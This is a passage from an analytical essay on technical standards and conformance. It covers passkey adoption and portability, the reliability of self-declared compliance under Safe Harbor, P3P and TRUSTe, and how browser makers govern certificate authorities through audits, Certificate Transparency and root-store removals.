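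Actual use is much lower. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from Dashlane, which sells a password manager. In the year to June 2026, 57 per cent of its users had at least one passkey, up from 40 per cent. But passkeys accounted for only 28 per cent of their logins at Google, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay. Even among security professionals, 43 per cent still log in to work with passwords, according to a survey by two login companies reported in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026).

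Phones and browsers made passkeys available almost everywhere, but websites decide whether the password still works. If an account accepts both, a criminal can ignore the passkey and steal the password. Offering passkeys does little for the least protected users until the website stops accepting passwords, and few websites have done so. Muncaster mentions one exception, the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, which has given Yahoo Japan users until spring 2027 to adopt passkeys.

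Japan's brokers provide some evidence of what happens when passkeys become compulsory. Criminals made 3,027 unauthorised trades through hijacked accounts in April 2025 and sold about ¥162.5 billion of securities, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Unauthorised Access and Trading on Internet Trading Services* (2026). The agency, the police and the brokers' association asked every online broker to require phishing-resistant login, such as passkeys. The monthly count fell to 102 in June 2026, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports three for September.

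Passkeys may have caused much of the fall, but other measures probably contributed. The count had already dropped to 195 by September 2025, and brokers were still making passkeys compulsory more than a year later. Japanese police and Microsoft also shut down a market for phishing kits aimed at Japan. Comparing customers with and without passkeys at the same broker would give much stronger evidence than the national totals.

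In October 2026 the count jumped to 139. The agency gave no reason, but that month SBI Securities, a large broker, disclosed suspected cases in which criminals had taken over customers' Google or Apple accounts and used the passkeys or password notes stored there (Mimura, 2026, *SBI Securities Suspects Unauthorised Logins via Hijacked Google and Apple Accounts*). SMBC Nikko Securities, another broker, warned customers of the same danger in *Beware of Hijacked Apple and Google Accounts That Store Passkeys* (2026) and told them that it could not check or change those accounts' settings.

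This weakness comes from a change in what counts as a passkey. The designers originally assumed a private key would always stay in one piece of hardware, as Shic explains in *Security vendors join forces to make passkeys more portable for everyone*, a post for the password-manager company Bitwarden. Vendors later let keys sync through cloud accounts so people who lost a phone would not lose all their logins. Syncing made passkeys practical for ordinary users, but it also gave criminals another way to break into accounts.

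If a broker accepted only keys that never leave a device, customers with synced passkeys would have to replace them. The brokers' warnings are only a few months old, so it is too early to call this definitional lock-in. But customers may already bear part of the risk. Tsukagoshi (2026), in *"Possibly No Compensation Without a Registered Passkey"*, warns that criminals also target people while they set up passkeys, and that brokers' compensation terms are vague.

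### Moving passkeys between providers

Synced passkeys also tied users to the company that stored them. People could move passwords to a new manager in an unencrypted text file, though this was risky. They could not transfer passkeys at all, as Pralle and Desai (2026) acknowledge in *Switching password managers is easy and safe on Android*, Google's announcement of a remedy. Someone with passkeys at 40 websites who switched managers had to create 40 new ones, so switching took more work with every passkey they added. Android Central's *Android makes switching password managers much easier* says that worry about this dependence had slowed adoption.

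Smaller firms moved first, as Katz and Shapiro's model would predict. In early 2023, developers from the password manager companies 1Password, Dashlane, Bitwarden and NordPass built a prototype for transferring passkeys. The FIDO Alliance published two draft specifications in October 2024, with Apple, Google and Microsoft among the contributors. The Credential Exchange Format sets out how to record passkeys, passwords and other login details in a file, and the Credential Exchange Protocol describes how to send that file securely. The Alliance approved the format in August 2025, according to *Portability without compromise*, a 1Password post by 1P_francine.

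Apple supported transfers on iPhones from September 2025. Shic reports that Android followed in July 2026, and by September Google's transfer tool worked with four password managers, including Google's own. Both companies have huge numbers of users, so their cooperation fits the case that Chen and colleagues describe. They also had a simpler reason, since the complaint about lock-in was putting people off passkeys.

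Users waited more than three years after the first prototype before they could transfer passkeys on both kinds of phone. The vendors fixed the problem without a legal order, which suggests that they will sometimes give up a definition or design that suits them. But easier switching between password managers strengthens the standard's position, because it removes a reason not to use passkeys without making them easier to replace with a different kind of login.

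FIDO Alliance's *Credential Exchange Format* (2026) shows how editors keep control of an open specification. All four of its named editors work for password-manager companies. Each file must carry the number of a published version, and products must ignore fields they do not recognise. The editors can therefore add optional features without disrupting existing products, but a change that breaks older products requires a new major version. The document is free to read, but it warns that developers may need patent licences to implement parts of it.

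Some passkeys still cannot move, including those that use a hidden counter as a security check. FIDO Alliance's *Download Credential Exchange Specifications* also lists the protocol as a working draft, although Bitwarden announced support for it on iPhones in September 2025. Early transfers worked only between apps on the same device, and 1P_francine wrote that transfers between devices would have to wait for the finished protocol. For now, someone switching from an iPhone to an Android phone can move passkeys into a manager that runs on both, such as Bitwarden, then import them into Google's manager.

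## How self-declared conformance works and how often the claims are false

Even when a standard is widely used, the only evidence that a product follows it is often the supplier's own word. American companies that receive Europeans' personal data have made formal declarations of this kind since 2000. Researchers have checked enough of these declarations, and of similar claims by website owners, to estimate how often they are false.

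EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose privacy protection the EU does not consider adequate. In 2000, the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on Safe Harbor, which let an American company receive the data if it declared that it followed seven privacy principles. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, and the Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. All three programmes call this self-declaration "self-certification", the term that ISO/IEC reject.

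### From scope to signature

The company first decides what its declaration will cover. Under Safe Harbor, it could promise to protect only its employees' records and leave out its customers'. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consultancy Galexia, found that 348 members passed a basic test of compliance, but only 54 of those covered all categories of data. A visitor who saw "Safe Harbor" on a company's website could easily assume, wrongly, that it applied to whatever they typed there.

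The company then compares its practices with the requirements. Under the Data Privacy Framework, it can carry out a documented self-assessment or hire an outside verifier, according to *Data Privacy Framework (DPF) Principles*, a guide from BBB National Programs, which handles complaints under the framework. The company must keep records and give them to enforcement agencies during an investigation, but this rule does not give customers access to them.

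A company could join Safe Harbor with a letter signed by a corporate officer, and nobody had to review its practices first. The letter described how the company used European data and where the public could read its privacy policy. The benefits began on the date of self-certification, according to the US Department of Commerce's *How does an organization self-certify that it adheres to the Safe Harbor*.

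The current framework adds a review before publication. The company chooses a body to handle complaints and submits its application, and the Department of Commerce tells it to post the approved privacy policy. The department adds the company to the public list only after the policy is online, according to BBB National Programs' *Data Privacy Framework (DPF) Services*. The reviewer works from the application and the policy, so a company with a good policy could still be listed even if it doesn't follow that policy.

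The company must reaffirm its compliance every year. Between those dates, an official may make a spot check or a customer may complain, but neither is guaranteed.

### Why a label can attract the wrong firms

An insurer that charges every driver the same price tends to attract the ones who expect to crash. Economists call this adverse selection. It arises when people know something about themselves that the other side cannot see, and an offer appeals most to the people the other side least wants.

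A self-declared safety label can attract careless firms more than careful ones. A firm with a good reputation gains little from the label, and a careful firm may spend months checking that it qualifies. A careless firm with no reputation gains more and can sign the declaration in an afternoon. Edelman (2009) explains in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that a label should reassure buyers only if safe firms are more likely to carry it than unsafe firms. It is not enough for most labelled firms to be safe, since most firms may be safe anyway.

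Take an invented market of 1,000 firms, of which 800 are safe. A buyer who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of getting a safe firm. Sixty per cent of the safe firms claim conformance, and so do 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. That puts the label on 480 safe firms and 180 unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a labelled firm is safe:

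P(safe | label) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.66 ≈ 0.73

The buyer should trust a labelled firm less than one picked at random. An unlabelled firm is much more likely to be safe, with a 94 per cent chance.

Suppose an inspector examines a random quarter of the labelled firms, identifies every unsafe firm among them and removes its label. In the last row of the table, the inspector also fines each unsafe firm identified $200,000.

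| | Safe firms with the label | Unsafe firms with the label | Chance that a labelled firm is safe | Chance that an unlabelled firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 480 | 180 | 73% | 94% |
| Random checks | 480 | 135 | 78% | 83% |
| Random checks and fines | 480 | 15 | 97% | 63% |

Checks alone help, but labelled firms are still less likely to be safe than unlabelled ones. The inspector would have to examine a third of the labelled firms just to make the two groups equally likely to be safe. Unsafe firms also have no reason to stop claiming conformance, because the worst that can happen is that they lose a label they weren't entitled to.

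If the label is worth $50,000 a year to an unsafe firm and the chance of losing it is one in four, any fine above $150,000 makes a false claim unprofitable on average. The table assumes that a $200,000 fine deters every unsafe firm except 20 that sincerely believe they conform, and that the inspector catches five of those. Fines may also deter safe firms that worry about making an honest mistake. But even if half of the safe firms dropped the label, a labelled firm would still have a 94 per cent chance of being safe.

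The result depends heavily on how often the inspector checks. If the inspector examined only one labelled firm in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $4.95 million to have the same deterrent effect.

### Privacy codes that nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a 2002 W3C standard, developed as part of an industry effort to regulate itself. It let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that software could read. A short version, the compact policy, was a string of three- and four-letter codes that summarised what the site did with cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser.

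By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected cookies from advertisers and other outside sites if they came without a compact policy, or if the policy stated that the site collected identifiable information without giving users a choice. Site owners therefore had a strong reason to publish a policy, but the browser could not verify that the policy was true.

In August 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to check them for invalid, missing and contradictory codes (*Token Attempt*, 2010). They found errors in 11,176, or 34 per cent. Amazon's policy consisted of the single meaningless code "AMZN". Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98 per cent of the faulty policies, because it checked only for combinations of codes classed as bad for privacy and ignored anything it did not recognise.

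Some errors were typing mistakes, and a few companies with many sites inflated the total. When the researchers counted each distinct policy on a domain only once, the error rate fell to 24 per cent. They also took most of their addresses from a privacy search engine's records, so the sites were not a random sample of the web.

But the program could not detect a false policy if its codes were valid. A technical blog had published a string of valid codes that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and the researchers found exact copies of it on 4,360 sites. They checked 30 of those sites by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the codes. If all 4,360 copies were false, 47 per cent of the compact policies in the study were faulty or untrue.

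Microsoft's own support pages recommended an invalid three-code policy to fix a technical fault in the browser, and Leon and colleagues found that policy 2,756 times. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a legally binding statement to consumers. Eight years later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had still not brought a case over a machine-readable policy. The market resembled the first row of the table, except that the browser also penalized sites that published no policy rather than a false one.

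### The Safe Harbor list

Connolly's study tested a declaration that companies made to a government department. On 17 October 2008 Galexia downloaded the whole Safe Harbor list, then searched each organisation's website for its privacy policy and checked the policy against one of the seven principles, the one requiring an independent and affordable way to settle complaints. The study did not examine how the organisations handled personal data.

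| Condition | Organisations left |
|---|---|
| Entry on the list | 1,597 |
| Not a duplicate, and collects European data | 1,571 |
| Membership is current | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy is reachable and mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy explains who settles disputes | 646 |
| That body is affordable | 539 |
| Claimed memberships of privacy and complaints schemes are genuine | 505 |
| Anyone can read the policy without a password or a request | 354 |
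| No misleading seal or claim of official certification | 348 |

The 348 organisations that passed were 31 per cent of Safe Harbor's current members. Critics could quote 22 per cent by counting all 1,597 organisations on the list, but that is too harsh, because those whose membership has lapsed are no longer declaring anything. Connolly also made a judgement about price, failing companies that sent complainants to arbitrators who charged up to $1,200 an hour. This judgement seems reasonable for a scheme meant for ordinary consumers. Even if all 107 organisations that failed at that step had passed everything else, 59 per cent of current members would still have failed.

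Connolly reports that the European Commission had found similar problems in 2004, when it examined a tenth of the members and found that fewer than half posted policies reflecting all seven principles.

Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members, nearly one for every five real members. Many were former members that had failed to renew. More than half of the false claims were over a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Forgetting to take down a notice is less culpable than inventing one, but European customers lose the same protection. Private Safe Harbor seal schemes did not reliably catch the false claims either, since 36 of the 206 organisations had current accreditation from one.

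The FTC then took action against six organisations for falsely claiming membership (Galexia, 2010). That number is equivalent to about 3 per cent of the false claims Connolly had counted. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat, but that false claims remained common.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe charged the companies it certified for privacy seals that they could display on their websites. It set requirements and reviewed applicants, but according to Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, it relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. The seal was therefore partly a self-declaration, although it looked like third-party certification.

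Edelman compared about half a million popular websites with and without the seal, using automated tests by the security company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed programs offered by the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal (0.38 per cent against 0.17 per cent), so TRUSTe did not meet Edelman's condition for an informative label.

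When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) disputed its conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants never earned certification and that every certified site had to change something first. This is a fair point about what the seal may have done for individual sites, but a scheme can improve all its members and still have worse members than average if it attracts bad ones.

The study has other limits. SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, so a site could fail the tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman argued that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Sites with downloads and sign-up forms have more ways to fail, but the difference persisted when Edelman compared only such sites.

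A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites failed, which Edelman attributed to more thorough checks on applicants. This result is less certain than TRUSTe's poor one, because three failures are too few to support much of a conclusion. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimated effect of the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though not statistically significant.

TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites a report that it revoked two in ten years. Users had submitted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led TRUSTe to conclude that a member needed to change its practices.

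In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over its public claim that it recertified every seal holder each year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe said that these were less than 10 per cent of the reviews due and involved clients on multiyear contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year.

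The complaint also concerned a sentence TRUSTe had written for its clients' privacy policies that described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients who used the old wording, some of them until autumn 2013. Connolly pointed out the error in December 2008 and called for its immediate removal. Anyone could have found it by reading the policies, but the FTC took almost six years to act.

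According to the FTC, TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process again, with a possible civil penalty of up to $16,000 for each future violation. Even if none of the payment was for the non-profit claim, it comes to less than $200 per missed review. TRUSTe charged clients as much as $7,999 a year, so for some clients that amount may have been less than TRUSTe saved by skipping the review.

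### From Safe Harbor to the Data Privacy Framework

WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts that the EU Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards of privacy and redress. Neither ruling was based on false declarations by companies, so neither required an end to self-certification, and negotiators kept it both times.

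Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework tightened the procedure. According to the US Department of Commerce's *How to Join Privacy Shield*, applicants had to identify an independent complaints body before they self-certified, and register with it if it required that. Under the Data Privacy Framework, the department also reviews each policy. These changes address several of the faults that Connolly found on paper.

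There is little evidence on current compliance. In the framework's first year, the Department of Commerce relied mainly on ad hoc searches of websites and social media and reported that it had detected no compliance issues, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024). A web search can catch a company that falsely claims to be a member, but it is unlikely to reveal that a real member sells data it promised to protect. Repeating Connolly's test on the current list would be a modest project and would at least allow a comparison with 2008.

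More than 3,700 organisations belonged to the Data Privacy Framework in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but its legal position is uncertain because the French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule.

A second threat concerns enforcement. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The European Commission had approved the framework partly because it understood that a president could not do this. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they saw no danger to it. Max Schrems,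 whose legal challenges brought down both earlier programmes, is preparing another, arguing that the ruling breaches the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the Department of Commerce, said that only a very stubborn offender should ever reach the FTC, because a complaint goes first to the company, then to the independent complaints body and then to binding arbitration. This process is a sensible way to settle individual grievances but a weak way to discover false declarations, because it starts with a customer who has noticed something wrong, and people rarely see what a company does with their data.

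### When a supplier's word is enough

Despite this record, there is a good case for letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Thorough checking is slow and hard to expand. BBBOnLine's more careful privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and closed to new applicants. By contrast, the Department of Commerce usually responds to an application in two to four weeks, according to the Insights Association's *Frameworks FAQ*. A small company can wait that long, and the government does not have to audit 3,700 businesses, most of which may be honest. European law lets suppliers declare the conformity of many products that carry the CE mark for similar reasons.

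A declaration also gives regulators grounds to punish a company that breaks it. The US Department of Commerce emphasises that companies joining the Data Privacy Framework make public commitments enforceable under American law. Without a published promise, a regulator that polices deception may have nothing to compare with a company's conduct. Connolly considered this public promise the entire legal basis of Safe Harbor.

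The argument works only if the promise is specific. One Safe Harbor member's whole policy was that it "maintains privacy measures that exceed Safe Harbor requirements". An investigator would struggle to prove that false. A vendor that publishes the exact version of its product, the tests it ran and the requirements it does not meet takes a much greater legal risk, so a buyer has more reason to believe it.

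Outsiders also have to be able to test the claim at low cost. Galexia was able to check membership claims across an entire national programme using public websites, so regular checks of that kind would be affordable, and even a moderate fine would deter false claims. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company deletes data when it says it does. For requirements like that, a regulator has to impose very large penalties on the few offenders it catches or send inspectors into companies.

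Microsoft could have programmed Internet Explorer to reject any compact policy with missing or meaningless codes, at no cost to users or regulators. Leon and colleagues expected that site owners would then have corrected their mistakes. However, the 4,360 sites with the copied string would still have passed this check.

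## Web certificates: rules enforced by browser makers

Internet Explorer accepted almost any privacy code a website sent, but browser makers check a website's identity much more strictly. If no outside company has confirmed that identity, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

A website owner gets a certificate from an outside company called a certificate authority. The owner creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the authority along with the site's name. The authority checks that the applicant controls that name, often by asking them to post a code at a particular web address. It then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the name to the public key for a limited time. When someone visits, the site proves that it holds the private key, and the browser checks the certificate's name, dates and signature.

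The browser recognises the signature because the browser's maker has put the authority's "root" certificate on a list called a root store. Authorities keep their root keys locked away and use them to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates for websites.

With few exceptions, any authority in the root store can vouch for any site. Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, a criminal who gets a false certificate from a careless one can impersonate the bank to any customer whose connection the criminal can intercept. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar, Wang and colleagues counted 618 organisations named as issuers of trusted certificates.

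Suppose, as a made-up example, that 99 careful authorities each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, and one careless authority has a 20 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁹⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 28%

Removing the one careless authority would reduce the figure to about 9 per cent, whereas making the 99 careful ones perfect would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

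### From Netscape's protocol to the CA/Browser Forum

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, wrote the first widely used protocol for encrypted connections, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and built it into that browser in 1995. The first public version had serious flaws, and Netscape replaced it with SSL 3.0 the next year. The IETF then took over the work and published a successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), in 1999. Browsers kept accepting SSL 3.0 for compatibility for another 15 years, until researchers at Google published a practical attack on it in 2014.

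SSL did not specify how carefully a certificate authority had to check its customers. Authorities competed on price, and some reduced their checks to an automated email. In 2005 authorities and browser makers began meeting as the CA/Browser Forum to agree on common rules. The Forum published guidelines for "extended validation" certificates in June 2007 and adopted its Baseline Requirements, which cover all publicly trusted website certificates, in 2011.

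Certificate authorities and browser makers, the two groups that write these rules, are both vendors but sell different things, so the CA/Browser Forum counts their votes separately. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) sets out the thresholds: a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers.

The Forum cannot punish anyone, and CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws v2.5* disclaim any "regulatory or industry powers" over members or others. The requirements bind certificate authorities because browser makers demand compliance as a condition of staying in their root stores. Browser makers can stop visitors from reaching a site whose certificate they do not trust, whereas they can offer passkeys but cannot make a website give up passwords.

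### Audits

An authority must pass a regular outside audit, usually every year. It normally chooses and pays the auditor.

Audits have missed some very large failures. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits before an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates in July 2011, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran, and investigators found about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but didn't tell the public or the browser makers. A Gmail user in Iran exposed it in late August after Chrome displayed a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

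In October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had published eight intermediate certificates with private keys that anyone could work out. A private key is normally a secret number of nearly 80 digits or more, but these were all whole numbers below 256, and one was 4, according to Otto (2026) in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second.

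The faulty keys were generated in April 2025 in a "ceremony", the formal procedure for creating an authority's keys. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that they went undetected for 18 months and through two independent audits. According to an auditor's statement published by emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, the audit of an earlier ceremony in 2024 included reviewing the plan and detailed script and testing controls over the private keys. Such work examines the procedure, whereas Helme examined the resulting certificates, which were public all along.

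### Public incident reports

When an authority breaks a rule, browser makers expect it to publish a report explaining what happened, why, and what it will change. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, hosts these reports on a public website where competitors and independent researchers can ask questions. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) had 96 followers within six days of its opening.

Rival certificate authorities have a commercial motive to look for each other's faults. In June 2025 one of them, Sectigo, noticed that eMudhra's lists of cancelled certificates carried invalid signatures. eMudhra explained that it had signed the lists for six intermediate authorities with the wrong key configuration (Mozilla, 2025). This was probably a sign of the larger problem, because eMudhra later said that the ceremony had produced two sets of keys and that it had published the weak set by mistake. Mozilla closed the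 case as fixed more than a year before anyone noticed how weak the published keys were.

Entrust lost its place as a publicly trusted authority because of the record these reports built up. In March 2024 it learned that more than 26,000 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Under the Baseline Requirements, it had five days to cancel them. Entrust was slow to act, arguing that the omission was harmless and that cancellation would disrupt its customers. The omission may reasonably have seemed harmless, but an authority that decides for itself which rules matter is changing the standard without a vote. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

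### Certificate Transparency

Incident reports depend on someone finding the fault. After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, but nobody can delete one unnoticed. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without enough of these timestamps, so a forger cannot fool that browser without publishing the false certificate. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

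The IETF published the first Certificate Transparency specification in 2013. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that browsers could not require it of every site at once without breaking many of them. Chrome began to require it for all new certificates in April 2018.

The logs exposed improperly issued certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's domain names without permission, and required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate company SSLMate, searched the logs and found more than 100 certificates that Symantec or its partners had issued improperly. Google's engineers concluded that inadequately supervised partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed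 this and put the number of faulty certificates at 127.

The logs help only where software checks them. In the eMudhra case, Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported that a safeguard in the major browsers would have exposed any misuse against their users. Other software, including programs inside office equipment and servers, also relies on certificates. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that forgotten systems may trust the weak certificates until someone updates those systems. The certificates do not expire until April 2040.

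### Removal from the browser

Browser makers' final sanction against a certificate authority is removal. DigiNotar was the first authority removed for poor security and forged certificates, according to *Mission Accomplished?* (2017). Browser makers blocked it within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar's certificates for public services, had to take over its operations and replace the certificates.

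Symantec got much gentler treatment. Google announced a plan in 2017 to withdraw trust in stages, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to its rival DigiCert for $950 million. The four Symantec brands that Kumar and colleagues examined accounted for about 8 per cent of valid certificates, so blocking them overnight would have broken a very large number of websites. A big authority can therefore expect more time than a small one for comparable faults.

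Browser makers have since made removal less disruptive for an authority's customers. Chrome can use the log timestamps to reject only certificates issued after a chosen date, while older ones work until they expire, which gives websites time to switch. The Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, but an authority cannot easily use that method to get around the log timestamps.

Chrome used this method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. It says that a certificate authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it in the root store.

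The eMudhra keys needed a faster response. The researcher reported them on Saturday 17 October 2026, and Otto recounts that Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours, followed by Apple on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday. On Thursday eMudhra announced that it was leaving the business, which it said brought in only 1 per cent of revenue. Its shares fell 40 per cent in two days. In November Chrome set a cut-off date for new certificates under eMudhra's last remaining root. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that the company had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

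Browser makers also remove roots for reasons other than misconduct. Chrome scheduled three DigiCert roots for removal in July 2026 because it requires separate roots for websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*. Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

### Fewer errors and more encryption

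Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that checked certificates against the Baseline Requirements and an older IETF specification. They ran it on certificates that Firefox trusted and counted those that broke a mandatory rule.

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
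| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Much of the fall in the last two years came from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in December 2015 and issued free certificates automatically. Of the 37 million valid certificates it had issued, only 13 contained errors. But older authorities must have improved too, because the number of faulty certificates had already fallen by 88 per cent between 2012 and 2015, while the total tripled. The program ignored rules that took effect after a certificate was issued, so stricter later rules did not make early certificates look worse.

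The weakest authorities improved much less. Nearly half of the organisations had made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates, and most of those organisations were small. A correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates listed for several organisations, including D-Trust of Germany, because of bugs in the program, but the general pattern did not change. Among the largest issuers, grouped by parent company, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust, with a correlation of 0.58. The researchers found no such relationship when they included small issuers.

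These errors are also an imperfect measure of danger. Every certificate issued by the food company Nestlé lacked a policy statement, but this probably harmed nobody. Verifying that an applicant controls the site's name matters far more, and the program could not check whether an authority had done so.

The growth of encryption is better evidence that the safety baseline rose. According to Google, Chrome loaded 30 to 45 per cent of pages over encrypted connections in 2015, depending on the device, and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020. Someone reading a small club's website on café Wi-Fi now usually has protection that only banks and shops once offered.

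The Forum's rules only partly explain the spread of encryption. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 increased demand for it, Let's Encrypt offered certificates for free, and in 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted site "Not secure". The rules did allow browsers to trust Let's Encrypt when it was new and had no reputation, because it had to meet the same requirements as every other authority. However, an encrypted site can still be fraudulent, because criminals can get certificates for their own fake sites.

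### The green company name

Certificate authorities sold extended-validation certificates as protection against fake sites. For a much higher price, they checked that the applicant was a real legal entity and that the person applying was authorized to act for it. Browsers then showed the company's name, usually in green, beside the web address.

Displaying the name only helps if people notice when it is missing. Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested this in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), before most people had seen the display, by asking 27 people to tell real sites from fake ones. Participants without training did not notice the new indicator and did no better than a control group. Those who read the browser's help file became more likely to accept both real and fake sites when no phishing warning appeared. With about nine people in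 each group, the study was too small to be conclusive, but vendors had good reason to run a larger one after seeing its results.

The name could also mislead people who did notice it. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and bought an extended-validation certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe. The registration and certificate together cost $177.

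*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reported a field experiment on a far larger scale, which removed the indicator for some Chrome users visiting real sites with these certificates. Their experience was close to visiting a fake site, where the familiar company name is also missing. Most measures of behaviour did not change. The researchers then surveyed people about 14 ways of displaying company names and web addresses, and none significantly improved their understanding of a login page's identity or security. Most of the team worked for Google, which wanted to simplify its address bar, but the result agrees with the independent study of 2007.

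Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox did the same in 2019. The display had lasted about 12 years after the first study cast doubt on it, which is fairly strong evidence of definitional lock-in. Certificate authorities had a premium product to protect, and they still sell it. But browser makers could end the display without the authorities' votes because it was part of their browsers.

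### The vote on shorter lifetimes

A certificate can become unsafe to trust before it expires, for example if the owner sells the domain name or a thief copies the private key. The issuing authority can cancel the certificate, but browsers do not reliably detect the cancellation. A shorter lifetime limits the damage without anyone having to act.

| Rule applies from | Longest lifetime | How it came about |
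|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months | First Baseline Requirements |
| 2015 | 39 months | Scheduled in the same document |
| 2018 | 825 days | Compromise ballot in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's decision |
| March 2026 | 200 days | Ballot in 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Same ballot |
| March 2029 | 47 days | Same ballot |

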